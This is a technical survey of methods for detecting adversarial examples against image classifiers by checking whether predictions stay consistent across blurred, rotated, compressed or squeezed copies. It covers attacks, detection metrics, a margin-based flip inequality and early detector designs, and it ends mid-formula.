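# Detecting adversarial examples by comparing predictions across transformed copies of an input, and what the extra copies cost

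## Adversarial examples, detectors and how detectors are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. One way to detect such inputs is to make several altered copies of each input (flipped, cropped, blurred, or with a little noise added), run the model on all of them and compare the predictions. The prediction usually stays the same when an ordinary photograph is altered in these ways, but often changes when an attacked one is. The method doesn't require changing the model, but every copy requires another run of a model, and some detectors make 50 copies of each image. It therefore matters how much protection the extra runs provide and how few are enough.

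Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the small change that most increased an image classifier's error, and found changes that a person could hardly see. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures. The best-known illustration is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. This changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, to "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). No pixel value moved by more than 0.007, which matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

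Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples work because many small changes add up. Take a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size m. If an attacker changes every input by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by εmn. When n is large, this can be a big shift even if ε is tiny. Even a small image has many inputs. Those in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs.

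The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ways to measure the change. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many pixels change. Most experiments on detectors use L∞, often with a budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value move by eight of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured such a perturbation at 0.067 on LPIPS, a scale of perceived difference between images, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG. A person looking closely could see the perturbation in a minority of images.

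### The attacks

Five attacks recur in tests of detectors.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step: it computes how the model's loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It is cheap, but later work, reviewed in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), showed that it understates how vulnerable a model is.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, repeats smaller steps of the same kind and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at much the same loss, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better.
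- C&W, from Carlini and Wagner, treats the attack as an optimisation problem. It looks for the smallest change that makes the wrong class win, working on the logits, the raw class scores that the model computes before turning them into probabilities.
- AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks with fixed settings, two of them versions of PGD, and counts the model as beaten on an image if any of the four succeeds.
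- Square, one of those four, needs no gradients. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, judging only by the scores the model returns.

An ordinary classifier has little resistance to these attacks. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 92.49% of clean images. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 47.17% under C&W, 25.75% under FGSM, and zero under both PGD and AutoAttack. The model's confidence is a poor warning sign. With a larger budget of 0.1, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that then misclassified 87.15% of images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

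### Detection and the other defences

Researchers usually sort the defences into adversarial training, input purification and detection.

Adversarial training changes the model. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem of finding the model parameters that minimise the average loss when an attacker picks the worst perturbation within the budget for every training image. In 2017, their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used four later adversarially trained classifiers as baselines, and these kept between 62% and 66% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both He and colleagues and Yun and colleagues regard adversarial training as among the most effective defences, but note that it takes a lot of computation and may reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

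Purification tries to remove the perturbation from the input, for example by denoising, and then classifies the cleaned image. This avoids retraining, though He and colleagues note that attackers who tailor their attack to the defence easily defeat it.

Detection adds a yes-or-no decision about whether to trust the model's output, without changing the model or the image it classifies. It does not supply the right label when the answer is no, so the system needs another way to handle a flagged input. The system of He and colleagues rejects it. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give the example of a radiology tool that must either act on its output or pass the case to a person. Because a detector is separate from the classifier, an operator can also add one to an adversarially trained model.

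### The generic detector

Detectors that compare transformed copies differ a good deal in their details, but nearly all of them follow four steps:

1. Make K views of the input. A view is one transformed copy, and the transformation should leave the true label as it was.
2. Run the model on the original and on every view.
3. Reduce all the outputs to one consistency score, a number that says how far the outputs on the views agree with the output on the original.
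4. Compare the score with a threshold chosen on clean inputs, and flag the input if it agrees with its views less than the threshold requires.

One run of a model on one input is a forward pass. Classification alone takes one, and the detector takes K + 1.

Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting*, describe the simplest case, which uses one transformed copy (K = 1). The network processes the image and the copy, and the detector measures the distance between the two sets of class probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so the detector computes it both ways and keeps the larger value. A large distance means low consistency. BEYOND, the detector of He and colleagues, uses far more copies, comparing each image with 50 views of itself.

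With more views there are more ways to do the third step. *AEGIS* (2026) lists entropy, the variance of the predictions and disagreement between labels among the measures in use. Kalita and Singh use six mild transformations and a score that is easy to follow by hand. Label stability, S, is the share of views that keep the original label. Confidence deviation, D, is the average change in the probability of the top class. The consistency score is

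C = αS + (1 − α)(1 − D), with α normally 0.5.

If two of six views change the label, S is 0.67. If the top probability also moves by 0.2 on average, C is 0.73.

The threshold can be set without adversarial examples. To flag about 5% of clean inputs, Yun and colleagues score n clean images for suspiciousness, sort the scores from low to high, and use the score in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, as the threshold. For 5,000 images, that is the 4,751st score. Any later input with a higher score is flagged. On 5,000 new clean images, this rule flagged 5.58%. The guarantee holds only while the clean inputs keep coming from the same source. When Yun and colleagues pixelated the clean test images, the same threshold flagged 78.78% of them. Choosing a new threshold on pixelated images lowered the rate to 4.88%.

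### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little unless we know what the attacker knew. He et al. and Yun et al. both test two settings. In the limited-knowledge setting, the attacker has full access to the classifier, including its parameters, but does not know about the detector. In the perfect-knowledge setting, the attacker also knows how the detector works and can mount an adaptive attack, looking for a perturbation that both fools the classifier and keeps the views in agreement.

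Kalita and Singh observe that detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them. Other kinds of defense had a similar problem early on. Defensive distillation, a way of training networks to resist attack, had cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks, which succeeded on every image they tried.

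### Measuring a detector

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags. Changing the threshold so that the detector flags more inputs raises both rates, so a TPR is informative only alongside the FPR at the same threshold.

The AUC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, and it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a random clean input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Kalita and Singh tested PGD with a small budget of 2/255 and measured an AUC of 83% for their consistency score, compared with 37% when they treated low model confidence as the sign of an attack. The 37% is below chance, which means that the attacked images tended to get more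 confident predictions than the clean ones.

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier and detector together either classify correctly or flag. It can exceed the TPR because some attacks fail to fool the classifier. In Yun and colleagues' C&W test, at an FPR of 5%, the detector flagged 90.46% of attacked images and robust accuracy was 96.14%. The measure is easy to inflate, since a detector that flags everything scores 100%. At an FPR of 50%, the same system reached a robust accuracy of 99.95% under PGD but accepted and correctly classified only 48.70% of clean images.

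A high AUC can hide a similar weakness, because it averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would accept. He and colleagues report an AUC of 92.01% for BEYOND against FGSM on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In their test at 8/255, the detector caught 61.05% of those attacks at a 5% FPR and 51.74% at a 3% FPR.

Even a 5% FPR may be far too high when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. A 5% FPR produces about 50,000 false alarms. With a TPR of 93.42%, BEYOND's result against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the detector catches about 93 of the attacks, so a person checking the flagged inputs would find roughly one real attack in every 540. For half of the flags to be real, the FPR would have to be near 0.01%. At that level, the threshold rule of Yun and colleagues needs at least 9,999 clean images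 to set a finite threshold, and the standard CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000.

Yun and colleagues worked out how the best threshold depends on the share of inputs that are attacks. If that share is p, overall accuracy is (1 − p) times the share of clean inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly, plus p times robust accuracy. Their figures for FGSM at 8/255 show the trade:

| FPR | TPR | Clean inputs accepted and correct | Robust accuracy | Overall accuracy, 1% attacks | Overall accuracy, 50% attacks |
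|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.67% | 91.77% | 71.43% | 91.57% | 81.60% |
| 5% | 86.79% | 88.53% | 91.54% | 88.56% | 90.04% |
| 10% | 95.42% | 84.60% | 97.26% | 84.73% | 90.93% |

When half the inputs are attacks, the 10% setting scores highest of the three. When 1% are attacks, the 1% setting scores highest, even though it misses more than two attacks in five. By the same calculation, the classifier with no detector would score about 91.8% in that case, slightly better than any row of the table. These scores count a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad, which is rarely true. At one attack per hundred inputs, the 1% setting is better than no detector if a missed attack is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. At one attack per 10,000, as in the example of the million inputs, a missed attack has to be about 160 times as bad.

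## Why a transformation changes the prediction on an attacked input

An attacker computes a perturbation for one exact grid of pixel values. A blur averages each value with its neighbours, a rotation moves the pattern onto other pixels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. A person still recognises the object, but the perturbation loses some of its effect on the model.

Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019), in *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, tested a classifier that sorted pictures into 15 categories of ships, aircraft and similar objects. It labelled one attacked picture "submarine" with about 73% confidence. When they rotated the picture by half a degree, the confidence in "submarine" fell to about 13% and the label became "carrier ship". They repeated the rotation on 1,000 clean images and the FGSM-attacked version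 of each. The confidence in the original label changed by about 0.5 percentage points on average for the clean images and 33 for the attacked ones.

Hiding part of the picture has a similar effect. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, slid a small dark block across CIFAR-10 images. In their illustration, the classifier kept the same label and most of its confidence on the clean image wherever the block was, but its confidence on the attacked image dropped sharply. The difference is not always large enough for reliable detection. Their detector's accuracy was above 62% for most combinations of classifier and attack, and 96.5% at best.

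How often a transformation undoes an attack depends on both the transformation and the attack. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reports the share of adversarial examples that stop working after each transformation. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the examples from attacks that take repeated steps. Changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 20% for every attack, and less than 5% for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM examples were the hardest to undo, and no transformation undid every example.

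Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, say that a useful transformation should change the prediction on an adversarial example a lot and leave the prediction on a clean image unchanged. These requirements conflict as the transformation gets stronger. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the conflict in a related setting, where attackers perturb computer-generated images so that they pass as real. Light JPEG compression made the detectors slightly more accurate on the attacked images, but with heavier compression the losses outweighed the gains.

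Adversarial examples are fragile under transformation because of how they are usually made, and an attacker can avoid this by planning for the transformation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a method for making examples that keep working across a chosen range of transformations. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) notes that JPEG compression protects much less once the attacker includes compression in the gradient calculation.

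### Instability around attacked images

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how sensitive a model is around clean and attacked images. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in one class for image x, and let a transformation add a small change e. To second order,

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + e·∇f(x) + ½ eᵀH(x)e.

The gradient ∇f gives the slope of the confidence at x, and the Hessian H gives its curvature. Through these two terms, a change of length d can move the confidence by at most dM₁ + ½d²M₂, where M₁ is the length of the gradient and M₂ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The eigenvalues were on average about ten times as large around adversarial examples as around the original images, so the same small transformation can move the prediction much further on an attacked image.

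They also measured how often the transformations recovered the correct label. Their attacks, tuned to make the smallest change that worked, had reduced accuracy to zero. Adding noise, compressing the image or reducing its colour depth raised it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.56% and 76.13% on clean images. The methods gave similar results when they distorted the image equally. Detection is easier than recovery because the label only has to change, not return to the correct one.

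It may seem odd that clean images stay stable, since a tiny perturbation can change their labels too. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain this with geometry. Suppose an image with n pixel values lies at distance d from a flat decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. If random noise moves the image to a random point within a larger distance r, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

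½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072, so for noise five times as long as the distance to the boundary, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. In so many dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost parallel to the boundary, whereas the attacker picks the direction that leads straight across it.

Real decision boundaries are not flat, and Sutton and colleagues measured higher rates of label changes. They took CIFAR-10 test images they could attack successfully in two-class tasks and tried 2,000 random perturbations on each. With perturbations up to five times the size of the smallest successful attack, at least one of the 2,000 changed the label on 2.57% of the images. At ten times the size, at least one changed the label on 40.57%.

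By the same reasoning, the prediction on an attacked image well past the boundary should also be stable, and Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise will rarely restore the correct label. Dziedzic and Krishnan's recovery rates seem to contradict this, but much of the difference probably comes from the attacks. An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the image only just across the boundary. Even then, if the boundary were flat, symmetric noise would carry the image back at most half the time. Recovery to 85% therefore implies that the boundary curves around many attacked images, which is consistent with the large Hessian eigenvalues.

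### The flip inequality

Kalita and Singh derived an exact condition for a label to change. It uses two quantities. The margin, γ, is the gap between the two highest logits on the original input. The logit displacement, Δ, is the list of changes in the logits between the original and the view, and its size ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A view can have a different label only if

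γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

Let a be the original label and j the label of the view, and let z_a and z_j be their logits on the original input.

1. Class j now scores at least as high as a, so z_a + Δ_a ≤ z_j + Δ_j, or z_a − z_j ≤ Δ_j − Δ_a.
2. The margin is the gap between a and its closest rival, so γ ≤ z_a − z_j. It follows that γ ≤ |Δ_j| + |Δ_a|.
3. For any two numbers p and q, (|p| + |q|)² ≤ 2(p² + q²), because the right side exceeds the left by (|p| − |q|)². Hence |Δ_j| + |Δ_a| ≤ √2 √(Δ_j² + Δ_a²).
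4. The last square root covers only two of the classes, so it is at most ‖Δ‖.

As an example, suppose a model gives an image the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck. The margin is 2. Three views might give these results:

| View | Displacement (cat, dog, truck) | New logits | √2 × size | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | −0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | 4.2, 3.6, 1.2 | 1.44 | cat |
| JPEG | −1.5, 1.0, 0.2 | 3.5, 4.0, 1.2 | 2.57 | dog |
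| Rotation | 1.5, 1.0, 0.2 | 6.5, 4.0, 1.2 | 2.57 | cat |

The blur could not have changed the label, because 1.44 is less than the margin of 2. The JPEG view and the rotation have displacements of the same size, but only the JPEG view changes the label. A large displacement is therefore necessary for a flip but doesn't guarantee one. The factor √2 cannot be smaller, because a displacement of (−1, 1, 0) makes cat and dog tie at 4, and √2 times the size of that displacement is exactly 2, the margin.

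The inequality holds for any classifier and any transformation, including on attacked images, where γ is the lead of the wrong class. A slight displacement can undo an attack that stops just past the boundary, because the margin is small, but only a large displacement will change the label if the attack continues until the margin is large.

### When consistency adds information

Views are useful only if they provide information that the model's output on the original input lacks. The original logits already contain the margin, so any new information must come from the displacement. Kalita and Singh state this as a redundancy condition. If the displacements are statistically independent of whether the prediction is correct, among inputs with the same original logits, then adding label stability and confidence deviation, the two parts of their consistency score, to those logits cannot produce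 a score that finds errors better than the best score based on the logits alone.

Checking consistency helps if correct and incorrect predictions with identical logits tend to change differently when the image is transformed. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018) gives an example with two photographs. The classifier was equally confident about both, but its output fluctuated across transformed copies of the one it had misclassified and stayed fairly steady for the other. This example alone doesn't show whether such pairs are typical.

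Kalita and Singh tested this in 201 evaluations, running every configuration with three random seeds. The models included convolutional neural networks (CNNs), vision transformers and small ensembles, and the images came from three sets of ordinary pictures and one of retinal scans. Each run used 1,000 images for evaluation. The six transformations were mild:

- a rotation of 2°
- a 10% increase in brightness
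- a 10% increase in contrast
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1
- a slight blur
- JPEG compression at quality 75.

A vision-language model classified 360 transformed images without access to the original labels, to check that the transformations had not changed the true label. It assigned the original class every time.

The size of the pixel change was a poor predictor of its effect on the labels. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the pixels about half as much as the brightness change did, but it changed 21.7% of the labels given by the frozen CNNs, compared with 2.8% for brightness. (A frozen CNN keeps its pretrained weights, and only a new final layer learns the task.) Dziedzic and Krishnan had found that the amount of distortion matters more than its type, but their comparison did not include brightness or contrast.

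### Results on clean images

On clean images, the consistency score was worse at detecting the model's errors than softmax confidence, the probability that the model gives its top class. The comparison uses AUC, which here is the chance that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one.

| Models | Runs | AUC, softmax confidence | AUC, consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CNNs | 48 | 87.6% | 81.9% |
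| Vision transformers | 36 | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 39 | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| Small ensembles | 36 | 85.1% | 78.6% |

For the frozen CNNs, consistency trailed the single-pass method by 4.3 to 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval), even though it used seven forward passes. Changing the relative weights of label stability and confidence deviation did not close the gap, and stronger transformations widened it. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, consistency's AUC fell from 90.3% at the mildest of five strengths to 75.5% at the strongest.

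Kalita and Singh tested the redundancy condition more directly. They sorted the images in 84 runs into ten groups by margin and checked whether the size of the displacement separated correct from incorrect predictions within each group. The average AUC was 51.5%, barely above chance. This test holds only the margin fixed, not the full set of logits, but it explains the poor results well. The mild transformations moved correctly and incorrectly classified images by similar amounts, and they mostly changed the labels of images with small margins. A detector of this kind will therefore raise most of its false alarms on clean images that the model was already unsure about.

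Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, obtained somewhat better results on clean images. They compared all the class probabilities for an image with those for its transformed version, rather than counting label changes. On ImageNet, this detected errors with an AUC of 85.2%, against 84.2% for softmax confidence. A small neural network trained on the logits of the original and five transformed copies reached 87.5%. These results are still consistent with the redundancy argument. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities depends partly on the original margin, so it can match softmax confidence without adding information. The small network was trained on examples of errors and received all the leading logits of the original image, which may account for some of its advantage.

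Flips can reveal errors even when a classifier was trained on flipped copies of its images, as classifiers often are. On CIFAR-10, Bahat and colleagues compared a classifier trained with flips and one trained without, and found no meaningful difference in how well the test caught errors. Training on flips encourages the right answer on each copy separately, but it does not force the outputs on the two copies of one image to agree.

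### Results under attack

The redundancy condition should fail when something has corrupted the original output, and Kalita and Singh predicted before running the experiment that consistency would beat confidence on attacked images. They used PGD with ten steps on 500 images per run, against 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attack took no account of the detector. The AUC now measures how well each score separates clean from attacked images:

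| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 37.0% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Consistency score, six transformations | 82.9% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| Label stability alone | 76.1% | 77.4% | 70.9% |
| Consistency score, noise only | 58.3% | 22.4% | 6.1% |
| Displacement of internal features | 91.4% | 93.6% | 88.8% |
| Mahalanobis score | 72.3% | 80.0% | 87.5% |

Consistency detected attacks better than confidence in all 42 runs at every budget. These figures apply only to an attacker who ignores the detector. When the attack also rewarded agreement between the views, consistency's AUC fell below chance in the most extreme setting, although few of those attacks still changed the model's prediction.

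Confidence does worse than chance at detecting these attacks because PGD maximises the loss, which keeps rising after the label has changed as the probability of the true class approaches zero. The attack therefore continues past the decision boundary. With a larger budget it goes further, until the model is more confident about nearly every attacked image than about an ordinary clean one. Flagging unusually high confidence instead would score 97.7% at 8/255, by the figures in the table, better than any other measure, but only 63% at 2/255. An attacker could also easily evade that rule by stopping the attack earlier. The C&W attack has a setting for how far the wrong class should lead. When Bahat and colleagues raised it on CIFAR-10, the AUC of softmax confidence dropped from a useful level to around or below 50%, but their comparison of an image with its flipped copy continued to work well.

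The flip inequality suggests why consistency weakens as a detection signal when the budget grows. A larger budget lets the attacker build a larger margin for the wrong class, while the six transformations stay as mild as before, so more attacked images keep their wrong label in every view. Dziedzic and Krishnan describe this as closing a "recovery window". The transformation must be strong enough to overwhelm the perturbation but weak enough to leave the object recognisable to the model, and when the perturbation is large enough, no strength does both. The result for noise alone also fits the geometric argument, since mild random noise rarely moves an image back across a boundary once the image is well past it.

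Confidence deviation can also miss a large change in the logits, because softmax probabilities flatten out near 100%. With two classes, a logit margin of 20 gives the winner a probability of almost exactly 1. If a view cuts the margin to 8, the label stays the same and the probability is still 0.9997. This may be why the full score did worse at 4/255 than at 2/255, while label stability alone did not.

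Kalita and Singh avoided this problem by measuring how far the features in the network's penultimate layer moved under the same six transformations. This gave AUCs of 89% to 94%, and they recommend computing consistency from features instead of predicted labels. Bahat and Shakhnarovich had similarly found that logits consistently worked better than probabilities for detecting ordinary errors. Features probably work better because they still change when a shift is too small to change the label or when the softmax flattens it.

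The Mahalanobis score also detected these attacks, without extra views and in a single forward pass. It measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of the training data. It did worse than the consistency score at 2/255, matched it at 4/255, and clearly beat it at 8/255, where the larger perturbation pushes the features further from normal. Feature displacement beat the Mahalanobis score at every budget.

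Consistency also helped detect errors on images with ordinary noise, which can make a model overconfident just as an attack does. On CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of added noise, it outperformed the margin by 5 to 11 percentage points. Blurring alone was the most useful transformation on these images, with an AUC of 87.8% against 75.3% for the margin. A blur removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on that noise. Consistency had no such advantage on images corrupted by blur or simulated weather.

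### The no-flip certificate

The flip inequality can also identify inputs whose labels the transformations are unlikely to change, without making any views of those inputs. Kalita and Singh call this a no-flip certificate. It needs a one-time calibration on n images, which do not have to be labelled:

1. For each calibration image, make the views and compute R, which is √2 times the size of the largest logit displacement.
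2. Choose an error level β, such as 5%.
3. Set the threshold as Yun and colleagues do for a false positive rate of β, but with the values of R in place of suspiciousness scores.
4. Certify a new input if its margin is above the threshold. This takes one forward pass.

A certified input can flip only if its R is at least as large as its margin, and therefore above the threshold. When new inputs come from the same source as the calibration images, this happens with probability at most β.

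In 84 runs with β at 5%, the certificate covered 23.2% of images on average. Coverage ranged from 1.2% on CIFAR-10 with the frozen CNNs to 63.5% with transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. In the worst run, 0.3% of images were certified and still flipped. The model was right on 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the others. The guarantee limits the share of all inputs that are both certified and flipped, not the error rate among certified inputs. When the rule certifies only 1.2% of inputs, that share can't exceed 1.2%, so a 5% limit holds automatically and provides no useful assurance.

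The certificate is of little use as a shortcut for detecting attacks, because an attacker chooses inputs that differ from the calibration images. An attack such as PGD produces images with large margins, which may easily pass the threshold even though their displacements can be much larger than those of clean images. A system that skipped the extra views for every certified input could therefore skip them for the most confident attacks. Even when the guarantee holds, the label can still be wrong, and the guarantee covers only the transformations used in calibration.

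## The main detector designs before and alongside BEYOND

Detectors in this family differ mainly in how they transform the input and how they compare the outputs. Some apply fixed changes such as smoothing, flips or small rotations, and others add random noise. Most of the designs date from 2017 to 2021, and their detection rates were measured on the networks and attacks of those years, against attackers who did not know about the detector. Attackers who knew about it later evaded several of these designs. One design, *AEGIS*, dates from June 2026.

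### Feature squeezing

Images usually hold more detail than a classifier needs, and the spare detail gives an attacker room to work. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed removing some of that detail and checking whether the prediction changes. For colour images they used three "squeezers":

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to a coarser scale. With i bits, it multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to a whole number, and divides by 2ⁱ − 1 again. Five bits leave 32 levels instead of 256.
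- Median smoothing slides a small window over the image, usually 2 × 2 pixels, and replaces each value with the median of the values in the window.
- Non-local smoothing looks for similar patches in a wider area of the image and averages them, which cancels noise but keeps edges.

If p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the original and p(x_k) the list for squeezed copy k, the score is

s = max over k of Σ |p_i(x) − p_i(x_k)|,

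where the sum runs over the classes i. This is the L1 distance, and it lies between 0 and 2. Half of it is the share of the probability that has moved from some classes to others. Xu and colleagues chose a threshold that at most 5% of clean images exceeded. For CIFAR-10 it was 1.1402, with 5-bit colour, a 2 × 2 median filter and non-local smoothing as the squeezers. The detector therefore needs four forward passes.

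Suppose the classifier receives an attacked picture of a cat and calls it a dog. To keep the sums short, let all the probability fall on three of the ten classes:

| Input | Cat | Dog | Frog | L1 distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | |
| 5-bit colour | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Median smoothing | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 1.36 |
| Non-local smoothing | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

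For median smoothing, the distance is 0.66 + 0.68 + 0.02 = 1.36. This is the largest of the three distances and is above 1.1402, so the detector flags the picture. With either of the other squeezers alone, the picture would have passed at this threshold. A score of 1.1402 means that 57% of the probability has moved between classes, so a change of label isn't enough by itself to flag a picture. If the top two classes swap places, from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the distance is only 0.04.

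Taking the maximum means one effective squeezer is enough to catch an attack. However, it also selects the squeezer that damages a clean image most, which raises the threshold.

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on eleven attacks, using 100 starting images for each attack. Half of the resulting images went into setting the threshold and half into the test. On MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, two squeezers caught 98.15% of the successful attacks at an FPR of 3.98%. On CIFAR-10, three squeezers caught 84.53% at 4.93%, and on ImageNet they caught 85.94% at 8.33%. The averages hide large differences between attacks, as these detection rates on CIFAR-10 show:

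| Attack | 5-bit colour | Median | Non-local | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| BIM (FGSM in repeated small steps) | 5.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepFool (shortest step across the boundary) | 50.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| C&W, L2 version | 80.9% | 97.9% | 91.5% | 100% |
| C&W, L0 version | 9.6% | 98.1% | 7.7% | 98.1% |
| JSMA (large changes to a few pixels) | 4.1% | 83.7% | 28.6% | 83.7% |
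| All eleven attacks | 30.9% | 83.6% | 49.0% | 84.5% |

(The C&W and JSMA rows are for attacks that aimed at the next class in the list.)

The median filter accounts for nearly all of the detection rate on CIFAR-10, and the other two passes add about one percentage point. They helped more on ImageNet, where the best single squeezer caught 81.6% of adversarial examples. The median filter is especially good against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, because an isolated extreme value is rarely the median of its window and so usually gets replaced, whereas rounding leaves it almost unchanged.

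FGSM and BIM, the oldest and simplest attacks, were the hardest to detect. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because they make larger perturbations than C&W, and squeezers remove small perturbations best. The arithmetic of rounding supports this. With five bits, the levels are about 8/255 apart, and the FGSM perturbation in this test changed colour values by about 4/255. A change of that size moves about half the values to the next level and leaves the rest at the same level, so on average rounding preserves the perturbation.

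Six of the eleven attacks were versions of C&W, which the detector detects well, so the 84.5% would be much lower for a mix with more attacks like FGSM. Xu and colleagues also chose the combination of squeezers by its results on the same attacks, although they set the threshold using only clean images. A stricter threshold also lowers the detection rate considerably. At an FPR of 1.28%, the detector caught 61.88% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10.

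### Rotations, shifts and flips

Tian, Yang and Cai (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Through Image Transformation*, rotated and shifted each image in many ways and trained a second network to decide from the classifier's outputs whether the image was adversarial. The method requires one forward pass for the original and one for each rotation or shift. It detected nearly 99% of C&W attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about the detector, and about 70% when the attacker knew about it and the detector chose its transformations at random.

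A trained detector can combine many outputs without a hand-written formula. But it has to learn from examples of attacks and, as Bahat and colleagues object, it is another network that an attacker can try to fool. They add that Tian and colleagues reported results for only one threshold.

Instead of training a detector, Mekala and colleagues adapted metamorphic testing, a way to test software when the correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input and checks that the output changes as expected. Here, a small geometric change should barely affect the classifier's confidence in the original label.

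One comparison proved not reliable enough, so the detector uses 60 strengths of the same transformation, such as rotations from 0.5° to 30° in steps of 0.5°. The cutoff at each strength is the mean change in confidence on clean images plus 1.5 standard deviations. For a rotation of 0.5°, that gives 0.48 + 1.5 × 2.12, or about 3.7 percentage points. The detector flags an image if its confidence changes by more than the cutoff at any of the 60 strengths. Checking an image takes 61 forward passes. Apart from the choice of 1.5, setting the cutoffs requires only clean images.

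They tried four transformations separately on 2,000 new images, with FGSM at a budget of 0.01 as the attack:

| Transformation | Attacked images flagged | Clean images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 79.3% | 97% |
| Scaling | 85.3% | 100% |
| Shear | 90.0% | 100% |
| Translation | 93.7% | 100% |

The figures of 100% are surprising. At a shear of 1°, the weakest of the 60, the cutoff works out at about 5.6 points. The largest change among the clean images used for calibration was 27.4 points, so at least one of them would have failed on the first step. With 60 chances to fail, some new clean images should also cause false alarms. Mekala and colleagues also tested only one attack, FGSM.

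Bahat and colleagues went to the other extreme and used one transformation, for a total of two forward passes. Their score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities for the image, F(x), and those for its transformed copy, F(t(x)):

D = Σ F_c(x) log [F_c(x) / F_c(t(x))],

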